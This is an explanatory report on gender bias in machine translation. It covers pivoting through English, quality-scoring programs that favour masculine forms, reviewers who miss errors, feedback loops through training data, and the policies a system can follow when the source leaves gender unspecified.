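Suppose an employer writes an English ad for a software engineer and has a machine translate it for a Spanish-language site like Get on Board. The system writes "ingeniero" and uses masculine forms throughout, where a careful translator would have written "ingeniera/o". If the ad attracts 100 applicants and the share of women is 14.6%, as it was for the unedited ads in Del Carpio and Fujiwara's experiment, about 15 of them will be women.

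With few neutral ads nearby, the careful translation would have raised women's share by 3.7 points to 18.3%. Most of that increase seems to have come from additional women, so we can keep the number of men the same:

- Men: 85.4
- Women: 85.4 × 18.3 / 81.7 = about 19.1
- Total: about 104.5

With the masculine translation, the employer therefore gets four or five fewer women applicants. The average ad on the site received 47 applications, so a typical employer would lose about two. If employers hired women in proportion to their share of applicants, the chance that a woman got the job would fall from 18.3% to 14.6%, so about one job in 27 would go to a man instead of a woman.

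The loss could be anything from zero to about twice this. Averaged over all the ads in the experiment, neutral wording made no difference, which implies no loss. But the 3.7 points may understate the effect of a fully masculine ad, because many of the ads were already neutral before editing. Editing raised the share of ads with no gendered words in the title and job description from 43.5% to more than 85%, so it made only about 42 in every 100 ads neutral. If those ads account for the whole effect, it was about nine points for each of them (3.7 / 0.42). That estimate is very uncertain, and the data are also consistent with an effect of only 1.5 points.

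None of the studies described here follows a machine-translated title all the way from the ad to the hiring decision, so the example depends on several assumptions:

- The employer would otherwise have published a neutral ad. If a human translator would have written "ingeniero" half the time, the average loss attributable to the machine is half as large.
- Adding masculine forms has the same effect as removing them, in reverse.
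- Applicants believe that the employer chose the wording. A notice saying that a machine had translated the ad might remove the effect.
- Few of the ads nearby are neutral. Where about half of them were, Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no significant effect.
- Latin American technology workers in 2020 are a fair guide to other applicants. In Germany, the wording of the title had no overall effect on applications for IT jobs.
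- Employers hire women in proportion to their share of applicants. In the experiment, women's share of the candidates whom employers kept after a first look rose by 4.3 points when few neighbouring ads were neutral, which fits this assumption. The results for actual hires come from less than a quarter of the ads and are too imprecise to confirm it.

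## How errors build up between the source text and the reader

A feminine job title can influence applicants or readers only if it is still feminine when it reaches them. A system translating "die Präsidentin", German for a female president, into Italian may go through English, where the noun has no gender. A scoring program may then rank a masculine translation above a feminine one, the surrounding words may become masculine too, and a human reviewer may miss these errors. Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools Transparency Note* warns customers who chain several AI services together that "the errors compound". This is only partly true for gender, because a clue later in the text can restore the gender that an earlier step lost.

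### Translation through English

For many pairs of languages, developers don't have enough paired sentences to train a system. One solution is to translate into a third language, the pivot, and from there into the target language. The pivot is usually English.

The German word "Krankenpfleger" means a male nurse. When it is translated into French through English, it first becomes "nurse", which can mean a man or a woman. The second translation uses only the English, and the most likely French for "the nurse" is "l'infirmière", a female nurse. Each step is defensible, but the result is a mistranslation. Similarly, "die Präsidentin", a female president, becomes "the president" in English and then the masculine "il presidente" in Italian. English drops the gender in both cases, so whether a man or a woman is mistranslated depends on which gender the second system usually chooses for that word.

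Both examples come from AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* (2020). The journalist Kayser-Bril used Google Translate to translate 11 occupations between German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish. He found that 182 of the 440 translations (41%) were wrong, and that most of the wrong ones replaced a feminine title with a masculine one. Google had marked 68 of the wrong translations as "verified", which it said meant that several volunteers had reviewed the translation and agreed that it was correct.

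The 41% error rate understates how often feminine titles were mistranslated. Eleven occupations in two genders across 20 language pairs make 440 translations, half of them from a feminine title. If we assume that nine in ten errors fell on those 220 (the article says only "vast majority"), about three-quarters of them were wrong. Some of the correct ones were easy because the target language uses the same word for both genders, like the Italian "l'insegnante" (teacher).

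Google's spokesperson blamed the lost gender on the pivot through English. The same process turned the French "le chef" (the boss) into "leader" and then into the German "der Führer". But the pivot can't be the whole explanation, because when Kayser-Bril translated "the developer is a woman" from English into French, which needs no pivot, the developer was still masculine in the French.

The test used short phrases, and Kayser-Bril cautions that the results might not reflect how Google Translate handles web pages or longer texts, where nearby feminine words often lead it to the right form. He checked the results by hand and, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Google Translate Audit*, dropped "computer scientist" from the analysis because the Italian "l'informatica" can also mean computer science.

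Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, tested whether translating directly between French and Italian preserves gender better than translating through a third, "bridge" language. They trained models on TED talks in ten languages, always pairing one bridge language with the others, so no model was trained on French paired with Italian. Each model translated 278 sentences in both directions, once through the bridge language and once directly. The source sentence always showed the person's gender. The table gives the share of gendered words that the models translated correctly when speakers referred to themselves, as in "I felt alienated".

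| Bridge language | Feminine, direct | Feminine, through the bridge | Masculine, direct | Masculine, through the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.2% | 19.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 15.1% | 18.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 23.8% | 29.4% | 50.6% | 45.7% |

The percentages are low partly because correct synonyms counted as failures, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages themselves. When English was the bridge language, translating directly instead of through English raised the feminine score by only one point. A model that has learned everything through English apparently keeps much of the problem even when it skips the English step. Pivoting through Spanish instead of English raised the feminine score by ten points, because Spanish adjectives show the speaker's gender. Pivoting through German didn't help, even though German also has grammatical gender, probably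 because German adjectives don't change with the speaker's gender in sentences like "I felt alienated".

Translating through English loses less gender information when another word in the sentence indicates the gender. For sentences about someone else, such as "my dad felt alienated", translation through English got 39.8% of the feminine words right, about twice the share for sentences in which women spoke about themselves. The masculine score was still much higher, at 58.3%. The models were small, trained on at most 267,000 sentence pairs per direction, so the results are evidence about how these errors arise more than about commercial systems.

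### Which systems still pivot

Several widely used systems still pivot for some language pairs. Microsoft says in its note that Translator picks a path according to model quality and might, for example, translate Swahili to Hindi through English. Customers who trained their own versions had to use English as the source or target language until November 2023, when Microsoft announced models between two other languages in *Custom Translator Direct Model Customization* (2023).

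Chrome and Firefox also pivot through English. In *Translation of Non English to another Non English*, a thread in a developer discussion group, Camden (2025) asked how Chrome's built-in translation tool gets from Japanese to Korean. Nathan Memmott of Google replied that every language pack translates between English and one other language, so the text has to go through English, though he said this might change. Firefox has a separate model for each direction and goes through English when it has none for a pair, such as Spanish to French, according to Mozilla's *Overview of Translations*.

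Language models have made the pivot less necessary. Since February 2025, Google Cloud's translation language model has worked between any two supported languages, even when neither is English, according to the *Cloud Translation release notes*. It is less clear which pairs on the free Google Translate website still pass through English. *Unraveling the Token Dynamics of Large Language Models for Machine Translation* (2026), which tested 15 language models on 22 language pairs, reports in its summary that quality scores were consistently lower for pairs without English. The study measured general quality, not gender, but it is a reason not to expect too much from dropping the pivot.

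### Scores that favour masculine forms

Quality estimation scores translations automatically, without comparing them with a human version. Developers use it to throw out bad training examples and to pick the best of several candidate translations, and translation companies use it to decide which texts need a human editor. A lower score for the feminine "la presidente" than for the masculine "il presidente" could therefore affect the result at any of these stages.

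In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 programs that score translations, including four general language models prompted to do so. They used pairs of professional translations from English that were identical except for gender. When the English left the gender ambiguous, both versions were equally good, but most programs scored the masculine one higher. Most also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording in Italian, Spanish and German, although the neutral version adds nothing that the English leaves out.

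Zaranis and colleagues then used English texts that made the gender clear, so that only one version was right. The table shows how often four of the programs failed to give the right version the higher score, and how many times more often they failed for women than for men. In the last two columns, the clue to the gender was in the previous sentence, which the program received in English and in a machine translation.

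| Scoring program | Errors, clue in the same sentence | Women's error rate ÷ men's | Errors, clue in the previous sentence | Women's error rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 24% | 7.03 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |

The last column is some of the best evidence that one error can lead to another. When CometKiwi 22 was given the previous sentence only in English, it made more errors overall (28%), but the errors were slightly more frequent for men. Adding the machine translation of that sentence cut the total to 19%, mostly by improving the results for men. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated sentence pushed the scores towards the masculine. If so, bias in the first translation affected how the program scored the second.

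Prompted language models had a different problem: they sometimes gave the right and wrong versions the same score. GPT-4o did this in 38% of the texts where the clue was in the previous sentence. A model that can't distinguish the two versions won't favour men much, but it also won't detect mistakes.

Small differences in score matter most where there is a cut-off. Zaranis and colleagues used CometKiwi 23 XXL to score masculine and feminine Italian translations of ambiguous sentences. A typical threshold of 0.8 would keep 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. If a developer applied those rates to a collection in which 30% of the translations were feminine, the feminine share would fall to about 26% (18.9 / (18.9 + 52.5)). That is a modest loss from a single filter, but a system trained on the filtered collection would learn from a smaller share of feminine translations.

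A scoring program's gender bias affects the choice among candidates less than the paper's introduction suggests. TowerInstruct, the translation model from the Italian test described earlier, produced 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence, and a scoring program picked the one it scored highest. Without this step, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 points. Choosing with CometKiwi 22 widened the lead to 46.8, and choosing with CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5. Both scoring programs improved general quality for both genders. A scoring program can only choose among the candidates it is given, so its own preference hardly matters if nearly all 50 are masculine.

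*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses whole short texts. It extends the collection of texts about 436 occupations that the Greek and French test used. A language model wrote a masculine and a feminine translation of each text, from English, Finnish and Turkish into 11 languages with grammatical gender. Each of the ten scoring programs analysed gave the two versions significantly different scores in every language pair it covered, and most programs covered 33 pairs.

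Averaged across programs, the scores favoured masculine forms most for jobs like ships' engineer and plumber, and feminine forms most for jobs like fashion model, childcare worker and midwife. The advantage for masculine forms was much larger. The tenth-largest masculine advantage was 15.4% of the scoring range, while the largest feminine advantage was 7.2%.

Those percentages are better for comparing jobs than for judging the size of the effect. For one program, the average difference between the two versions was 104% of its range, which is impossible if the range covers individual texts. CometKiwi 22's scores for the two versions differed by 0.01 on average, while its scores ranged from about 0.62 to 0.87. A difference that small would change which translation scored higher only when the scores were already close.

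### One choice, several wrong words

Suppose the German article about the president continues and reads, in English, "The new president is tired. She was elected in May." A correct Italian version is "La nuova presidente è stanca. È stata eletta a maggio." If the system translates the president as male, it produces "Il nuovo presidente è stanco. È stato eletto a maggio." Five words change to the masculine form, while "presidente" stays the same because the noun has one form for both genders.

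Within a sentence, such errors tend to spread through grammar. In a manual check of 100 passages translated from English speech into Italian and French, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) found that words that had to agree in gender did so whether the gender was right or wrong. Words without a grammatical link could differ. For example, one translation gave a woman the feminine "chercheuse" (researcher) and the masculine "professeur". A job title in the wrong gender therefore makes its article and adjectives wrong too, but not necessarily the person's other job title.

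Whether a mistake carries over from one sentence to the next depends on how much text the system processes at once. Microsoft's note says that most available systems, including its own, translate a document sentence by sentence, without using earlier sentences. Such a system can't carry a mistake forward, but it can easily repeat one by using the same default each time. In the example, it would probably translate the tired president as a man and the elected one as a woman, because only the second English sentence contains "she".

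*A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) illustrates how errors arise when a biography is translated. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" contains enough information to identify her gender, but the next Spanish sentence begins "Recibió el Premio Nobel", with no pronoun, and is translated as "He received the Nobel Prize". From English to Spanish, "the distinguished scientist" becomes "el distinguido científico", in which all three words are masculine.

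Stella, a product manager at Google Translate, describes a test set of such biographies, each 8 to 15 sentences long. It covers equal numbers of men and women, plus 12 rock bands and sports teams to catch systems that write "he" or "she" where they should write "it" or "they". When translating into English, Google's newer models made 67% fewer gender errors than its previous ones because they use information from the surrounding sentences.

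More context can also introduce errors. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024) examined literary passages with dialogue and found that stereotyped descriptions of character or manner outside the dialogue changed the gender given to people inside it in translation. A system that reads the whole document could likewise use its own first masculine "presidente" as evidence of gender and make every later mention masculine.

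An error may be more likely to pass a quality check if it is consistent. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a check in which a language model reads the full translated document. The instructions for one stage tell the model to judge "only internal consistency, not correctness". A translation that refers to the female president as a man throughout would pass that stage, while one that gets her gender right in half the sentences might fail. To catch the consistent error, another stage would have to compare the translation with the source.

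Counting errors is difficult for the same reason. An editor has to change all five Italian words, although the system made only one or two decisions. Filandrianos and colleagues note that some human scoring methods penalise a wrong gender once, while others penalise every word it affects. They found that scoring programs behave a little like the second kind, because the score gap between masculine and feminine versions tended to grow with the share of gendered words in the text. The correlation was positive for all ten programs but mostly weak, at about 0.2 or less.

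### Reviewers who miss the error

Much machine translation is never reviewed by a person. Microsoft's note says that having a person correct the output costs more than 1,000 times as much as the raw translation. It recommends human review for medical records and wherever a mistake could affect someone's rights. It also lists "high-severity errors" that could embarrass the speaker or cause real damage, including a wrong title such as "King" for "Crown Prince". The note covers wrong pronouns separately, under bias, so a company that checks only for the listed errors might miss them.

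Reviewers also miss many errors. In the earlier European Medicines Agency example, three people left the agency's woman director with masculine titles. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, which covers errors of all kinds in specialised texts, translators left 131 of 358 machine errors (37%) untouched and replaced another 33 with something that was still wrong, so they properly corrected 54%. The study's language-technology experts properly corrected 72% of theirs. Gender errors could be easier to catch than technical ones, because spotting them takes no specialist knowledge, or harder, because the wrong sentence still reads well.

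Software can highlight suspicious words for the reviewer. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negatives, and the automatic highlights marked most of them. The highlights did not make editing consistently faster, and their usefulness depended on the language, the type of text and the editor's speed.

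None of the planted errors that Sarti and colleagues give as examples involved gender, and there is reason to expect worse results for errors that do. One set of highlights came from a scoring program in the same family as those that favoured masculine forms. Another marked the places where the translation model was uncertain, but a model can be confident and still get gender wrong, like the ones that made a mechanic masculine in all 128 sampled translations. If the highlights miss a gender error such as "il presidente", a reviewer who relies on them would have less reason to check it than the words around it.

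The pivot through English also makes the error harder to detect. A reviewer who knows Italian and English but not German may check the Italian against the intermediate English and find nothing wrong, because "il presidente" is a correct translation of "the president". The museum experiment suggests that readers who know only Italian are even less able to notice the error.

### What happens to 100 feminine mentions

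Suppose a company translates German documents containing 100 feminine mentions of people into Italian through English. If each step loses mentions independently of the others, multiplying the survival rates of the steps gives the share of mentions that survives. No study has measured all the steps on the same text, so every rate in the table is an assumption.

| Step | Assumed share that stays feminine | Mentions still feminine |
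|---|---|---|
| Translation through English | 70% | 70 |
| Choice among candidates by a scoring program | 95% | 66.5 |
| Agreement with the rest of the document | 90% | about 60 |

The 70% is much more favorable than Kayser-Bril's results for isolated titles because running text contains more clues. The 95% is based on how little the choice of candidate changed in Zaranis and colleagues' experiment. The 90% is a guess. The table omits the filtering of training data, which happens before anyone submits a text, so any effect it has is already part of how well the system translates.

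Human reviewers, by contrast, mostly correct earlier errors. An error reaches the reader only when the machine makes it and the reviewer misses it. If reviewers correct half of the 40 wrong mentions (also an assumption, close to the translators' 54%), 80 of the 100 mentions end up right and 20 (40% × 50%) stay wrong.

However, the steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 50 of the 100 mentions have a clear clue, such as a pronoun in the same sentence, and never go wrong. To keep the same averages, the other 50 must stay feminine at rates of 40%, 90% and 80% in the three steps. About 14 of them do (50 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8), which makes the total 64 instead of 60. Fewer mentions are lost overall when the same ones are at risk at every step, because a title that has already become masculine can't be lost again. But nearly all of the harm then falls on the women whose texts contain no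 clear clue.

The total also doesn't show how the errors cluster. If the 100 mentions refer to 100 different women, about 40 of them are misgendered before review. If all 100 refer to one woman and the system translates the document consistently, the result is likely to be closer to 100 right or 100 wrong than to 60 right. A reviewer who notices the problem once will probably fix it everywhere.

Context can also undo losses from any earlier step, which multiplying survival rates doesn't account for. Stella's 67% reduction in errors gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be, although it comes from translation into English and mostly concerns pronouns. If a system that reads the whole document corrected 67% of the 40 wrong mentions, about 87 would be right before review and about 93 after it.

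That recovery is possible only if the English keeps some clue to the person's gender. An article about the president will probably keep "she". But a German staff list might have only "Direktorin: A. Weber", which becomes "Director: A. Weber" in English and then the masculine "Direttore" in Italian. The rest of the English list won't help. If the second system always chooses the masculine for that title, every woman on the list who holds it gets the masculine form unless a reviewer checks the German.

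## Do biased translations become training data for later systems?

Biased translations probably do become training data to some extent, but no published study seems to have tracked gender in a translation system through several rounds of retraining. When people publish machine translations online and developers collect web text to train the next system, that system could write even fewer feminine forms. *ConGA*, a recent paper, warns that biased translations may be "re-absorbed into future training cycles, amplifying gender imbalance over time".

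*ConGA* did not test whether biased translations become training data for later systems. It ran two models once each and retrained neither. Its results do show what kind of text would enter the training data if such translations were reused. When the English did not specify a person's gender but the Italian translation did, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART used them 221 and 29 times.

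The claim is true only if machine translations make up a meaningful part of the training text and contain fewer feminine forms than the text used to train the system that produced them. The next system then has to learn to use fewer feminine forms too.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages, each with a translation elsewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. The collection leaves out sentences with no translation and includes originals and human translations, so this figure is not the machine-translated share of the web. In the underlying web data, only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had a translation.

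The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. On an automatic quality scale, translations averaged 74.5 when a sentence existed in two languages and 68.3 when it existed in eight or more, which suggests that the widely translated sentences were translated in bulk by machine. Such sentences were much more common in languages with little text online, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the web text in those languages. Most of the English sentences they sampled came from low-quality articles on subjects like being taken more seriously at work, probably written and translated to earn advertising money.

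The study didn't measure gender, and its web data dates from 2017 to 2020. The software that matched the sentences also favours machine translations over human ones, so the study may have overcounted them. If most bulk translation starts from English, it adds many masculine defaults to languages like Spanish and Italian, but few to genderless languages or to English itself. English sentences that existed in eight or more languages were also shorter, averaging 60 characters compared with 104 for those in two, so they probably contain fewer clues to anyone's gender.

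The amount of machine-written text has grown since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. These estimates don't separate translation from other uses, and they include pages partly written by people, so neither study gives a usable figure for the share of training text that is machine-translated.

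### Feminine forms lost in one pass

In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of translation system on European Parliament proceedings, then had each one translate the sentences it had learned from. The output was less varied than the human text in the training data on all nine of their measures, for English paired with both French and Spanish.

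One of their examples is the French word for "president". The last column below follows from their counts of the singular forms.

| French text | "président" | "présidente" | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.56% |
| Transformer (the design behind most current systems) | 92,946 | 617 | 0.66% |
| Phrase-based statistical system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.50% |
| LSTM (an older neural design) | 95,272 | 291 | 0.30% |

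The Transformer kept about 42% of the feminine share and the LSTM about 19%. The systems had already seen the correct translation of every sentence, so the loss could be larger on new text. The result also covers only one word, for a job that men mostly held. For a word like "nurse", a system might well write more feminine forms than its training data contained.

### What happens when a system learns from machine output

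Developers sometimes deliberately train a "student" system on a "teacher" system's translations, a technique called distillation, partly because machine output is easier to learn from than human text. In *On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation* (2020), the teacher translated text and the students translated speech. The students had access to the speaker's voice, which can give a clue to gender, but they still picked up the teacher's masculine default for words about the speaker. Further training reduced this bias, but it remained higher than in a system trained without a teacher. This is direct evidence that a translation system can inherit the default from another system's output, though the test covered only one step from teacher to student.

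Studies of models trained over repeated rounds on earlier models' output come from outside translation. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In the categories they analysed, about 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as female. In each round after that, they added 5,000 photographs, some labelled by the latest model and the rest by people, and trained a new model on all the data. After 16 rounds, the female share was 95% when the model labelled half of the new photographs and 97% when it labelled four-fifths. Of the total increase of 25 to 27 percentage points over the human labels, 20 came from the first model, before any feedback. In categories with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male.

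Feedback did much less damage where the first model closely matched its data. In a collection of pictures in which half were dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds, even when the model labelled four-fifths of the new pictures. Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the drift. If no model departs from its training data by more than d, and people supply a fraction h of the new data, the total drift can't exceed d / h. In the cooking example, d was about 20 points, so the limit was 40 points when people supplied half the labels and 100 when they supplied a fifth. A share that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points, so neither limit constrains the increase.

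When models train only on the output of earlier models, a group can disappear completely. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image generators, each on the pictures made by the one before. With celebrity photographs, the minority gender group eventually fell to 0% of the output. This isn't inevitable, because with another set of faces the pictures deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. The decline was also much slower with an even mix of human and machine data, which is the more realistic case for translation.

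Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the closest experiment with text, in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written English biographies, then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had helped to write. In some runs the model continued a human-written biography from its opening, and in others it wrote a new one after seeing three human-written examples. In each round, they either kept training the same model or restarted from the original one. The scores below measure how unequally the model recognised men's and women's occupations, and higher scores are worse.

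| Set-up | Before | After 1 round | Highest | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, completes openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, writes new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarted model, completes openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, writes new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round in every set-up, then fluctuated without rising steadily. By the time it returned to 13.5, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. The model may have treated men and women more equally only because it had become bad at the task. Proskurina and colleagues used a very small model and no translation, so their results mainly show that feedback can increase gender bias in text.

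Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the loop. According to *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), speech translation models don't closely follow the gender each word usually has in their training data, although both the data and the models lean masculine overall. If that holds for text translation too, removing half the uses of "présidente" from the training data might not halve them in the output. Losing feminine forms across many words could still matter.

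### How far the share of feminine forms would fall

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. Call the feminine share of gendered references in human text f₀. Machine translations make up a share s of the training data, and each system keeps a fraction k of the feminine share it learned from. If one system's training data has a feminine share of f, then the next system's data will have

(1 − s)f₀ + skf

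The first term is the human text, which doesn't change, and the second is the previous system's output. The share stops falling when this expression equals f, which happens at

f = (1 − s)f₀ / (1 − sk)

If f₀ is 30%, s is 40% and k is 0.7, the share falls from 30% to 26.4% after one round, 25.4% after two and 25.1% after three, and settles at 0.18 / 0.72 = 25%. The loss is lasting, but it levels off because new human text keeps replacing some of what each system drops.

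In this example, feedback does less harm than the system's own default. The first system turns a 30% share in its data into 21% in its translations (0.7 × 30%). Once the data has settled at 25%, the translations contain 17.5%. The default therefore lowers the share by nine points, and feedback lowers it by another 3.5. The total of 12.5 points is within Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which is 9 / 0.6 = 15 points here.

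The result depends heavily on how much human text remains. The table shows where the feminine share of the training data settles. It includes a k of 0.4 because that is close to the Transformer's figure for "présidente".

| Machine share of the data | k = 0.7 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 28% |
| 40% | 25% | 21% |
| 80% | 14% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If Thompson and colleagues are right about languages with little online text, the ones that also have grammatical gender could be near the bottom of this table, while French is near the top.

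The model's weakest assumption is that k is the same for every word. Suppose human text uses the feminine 55% of the time for one job and 45% for another, and a system always writes the more common form. If 40% of the next system's training data is machine text, that data will be 73% feminine for the first job and 27% for the second. The gap between the jobs grows from 10 points to 46, but the average is still 50%, so a count of all feminine forms would show no change. The cooking experiment showed similar shifts in both directions.

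The model also holds the share of feminine forms in human text constant. That share might rise as more women enter a profession, and old translations would then slow the change in the training data. It might also fall if people who read or edit machine translations start to copy their wording.

### What would weaken the loop

Developers can filter out machine translations, which lowers s. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations because they worried about training on them. Other companies' translations would need their own watermarks. Thompson and colleagues suggest treating sentences that exist in many languages as suspect. The developers of ParaCrawl, a large collection of translated web text, also told them that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins remove most of the paired text in smaller languages. The rules evidently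 work, but they leave developers little to train on in those languages.

Without such traces, developers need a detector that can identify machine-written text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies this approach for data of unknown origin. Detection may be hardest in languages other than English, where it matters most. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested on such languages caught only about 15% of the machine-written text. In the example above, removing 15% of the machine text would raise the settled share from 25% to only 25.6%, while removing half would raise it to 27.3%. Filtering by quality score could make the bias worse, since many scoring programs favour masculine forms.

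Correcting translations before publication raises k instead. If editors restored half of the feminine forms that the system dropped, k would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and the share would again settle at 27.3%. Developers who use distillation can get some of this benefit without editors. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found less gender bias in student models trained on several translations of each sentence than in those trained on one. Sampling the translations at random worked better than taking the most probable ones.

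Post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from most of its data, could also raise k. *ConGA* suggests using its annotated sentences to train models to prefer one translation over another. This seems the most promising option for a developer who can't tell where the training text came from, because it works directly on the output. Manna and colleagues' Italian test gives this approach some support, since TowerInstruct had a weaker masculine default than TowerBase, the same model before instruction training.

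Even a complete fix would take a few rounds to show in the data. If the share had settled at 25% and every new system kept all the feminine forms it learned (a k of 1), the share would rise to 28% after one round and 29.2% after two. This assumes that new translations replace old ones, but web pages can stay online for years, so recovery would probably be slower.

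## What a system should write when the source gives no gender

Before developers can remove a masculine default, they have to decide what the system should write instead. Measurements can't fully settle this, because each option is better for some people and worse for others. Suppose someone translates "The nurse called this morning" and "The engineer called this morning" into Spanish, and nothing else in the text indicates the callers' gender. The Spanish needs "la enfermera" or "el enfermero" for the nurse and "la ingeniera" or "el ingeniero" for the engineer, unless the translator rewrites the sentence.

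### Five policies for a nurse and an engineer

The GRAPE score, developed by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, uses two reference distributions, which they name with terms from Deery and Bailey (2022). A system has predictive accuracy if its output matches the actual gender split in each job, and normative correctness if its output matches an ideal such as an even split. Although researchers can report both scores, a developer has to choose which standard a system should meet.

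The table compares four ways of picking one gender. It assumes that women are 85% of nurses, as in the Basque figures, and 20% of engineers.

| What the system writes | Wrong for nurses | Wrong for engineers | Wrong for women engineers | Wrong for male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority gender every time | 15% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| A random choice that matches employment | 25.5% | 32% | 80% | 85% |
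| A random choice, half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The masculine every time | 85% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Choosing a gender from labour statistics works best for women nurses and male engineers, who belong to the majority in their jobs. A system that always writes the majority gender makes the fewest mistakes, but every mistake misgenders a woman engineer or a male nurse. Picking the gender at random, in proportion to the statistics, leads to more mistakes but gives readers a more accurate picture of who does each job. The developer also has to decide which country's statistics to use, since a Spanish translation might be read in Spain or Colombia.

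An even split gives everyone the same chance of being misgendered. Compared with the majority rule, it helps women engineers and male nurses, but women nurses go from never being misgendered to being misgendered half the time. If the two jobs are equally common, an even split makes almost as many mistakes as always writing the masculine (50% against 52.5%). An even split seems a poor way to write about a real person. It makes more sense for invented people, such as the engineers in a maths textbook, because no real person is misgendered and only the readers' picture of the job matters. In either case, the system would have to choose once per person, or a nurse could change gender between paragraphs.

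Neutral wording avoids guessing a gender, but it is much easier in some languages than in others. English has "they", and most Dutch job titles can refer to anyone. German has "Pflegekraft" (care worker) for the nurse but no equally ordinary word for the engineer. A Spanish translator could write "Llamaron de enfermería" (someone called from nursing), which sounds natural but omits that the caller was a nurse. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) explain in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* that a Ukrainian noun for one person has to be masculine or feminine.

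Non-binary people gain most from neutral wording, since any policy that picks a masculine or feminine form misgenders them. Neutral wording does less to make women visible. In the German celebrity experiment, participants thought of only slightly more women after a neutral prompt than after a masculine one.

A system that defaults to neutral wording may also use it where the source states a gender. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) argues that readers of the Hindi should still be able to recover a gender that the English expressed. Hindi has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in many past-tense sentences the verb doesn't show the gender of the person who acted. "She worked as a nurse" can therefore be translated into fluent Hindi that could equally describe a man. The objection to translations that make women disappear applies to this one too.

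Showing both forms leaves the decision to the user. This works well for a writer who knows who called and can read enough Spanish to pick the right version. Someone who has only received the message can't pick, but learns that the original didn't specify a gender. Putting both forms into the text ("el ingeniero o la ingeniera") suits a job advertisement, but in a message about one caller it suggests that whoever took the call didn't notice the caller's gender.

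The remaining option is to ask the user, which takes time. In Savoldi and colleagues' editing experiment, a feminine sentence took about 19 seconds longer to correct than a masculine one. If answering a question took five seconds and removed all the extra work, asking would save time overall if more than about a quarter (5 / 19) of the people described were women. It would also spread the work more evenly, because texts about men would need an answer too. But the calculation applies only to people who would otherwise correct the text. Someone who wants the gist of an email will find the question a nuisance and often won't know the answer.

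The best policy depends on the text. "They" seems the best default for translation into English, while asking the user which gender is meant seems worth the interruption for a CV or an official letter. The case for choosing a gender from labour statistics is strongest when the system must give one answer about a real person and nobody is available to ask.

### Two translations instead of one

According to Google's help page, Google Translate shows both a feminine and a masculine translation for single words in "several languages", and for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. It lists the translations alphabetically by label, so in English the feminine comes first. Sometimes it shows only one translation, with a message that gender-specific translations are "limited".

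Google's 2018 system learned from invisible gender markers in its training data to produce masculine and feminine translations, according to Fairslator, a rival tool for removing bias from translations. The two versions often differed in more than gender, so the system failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*).

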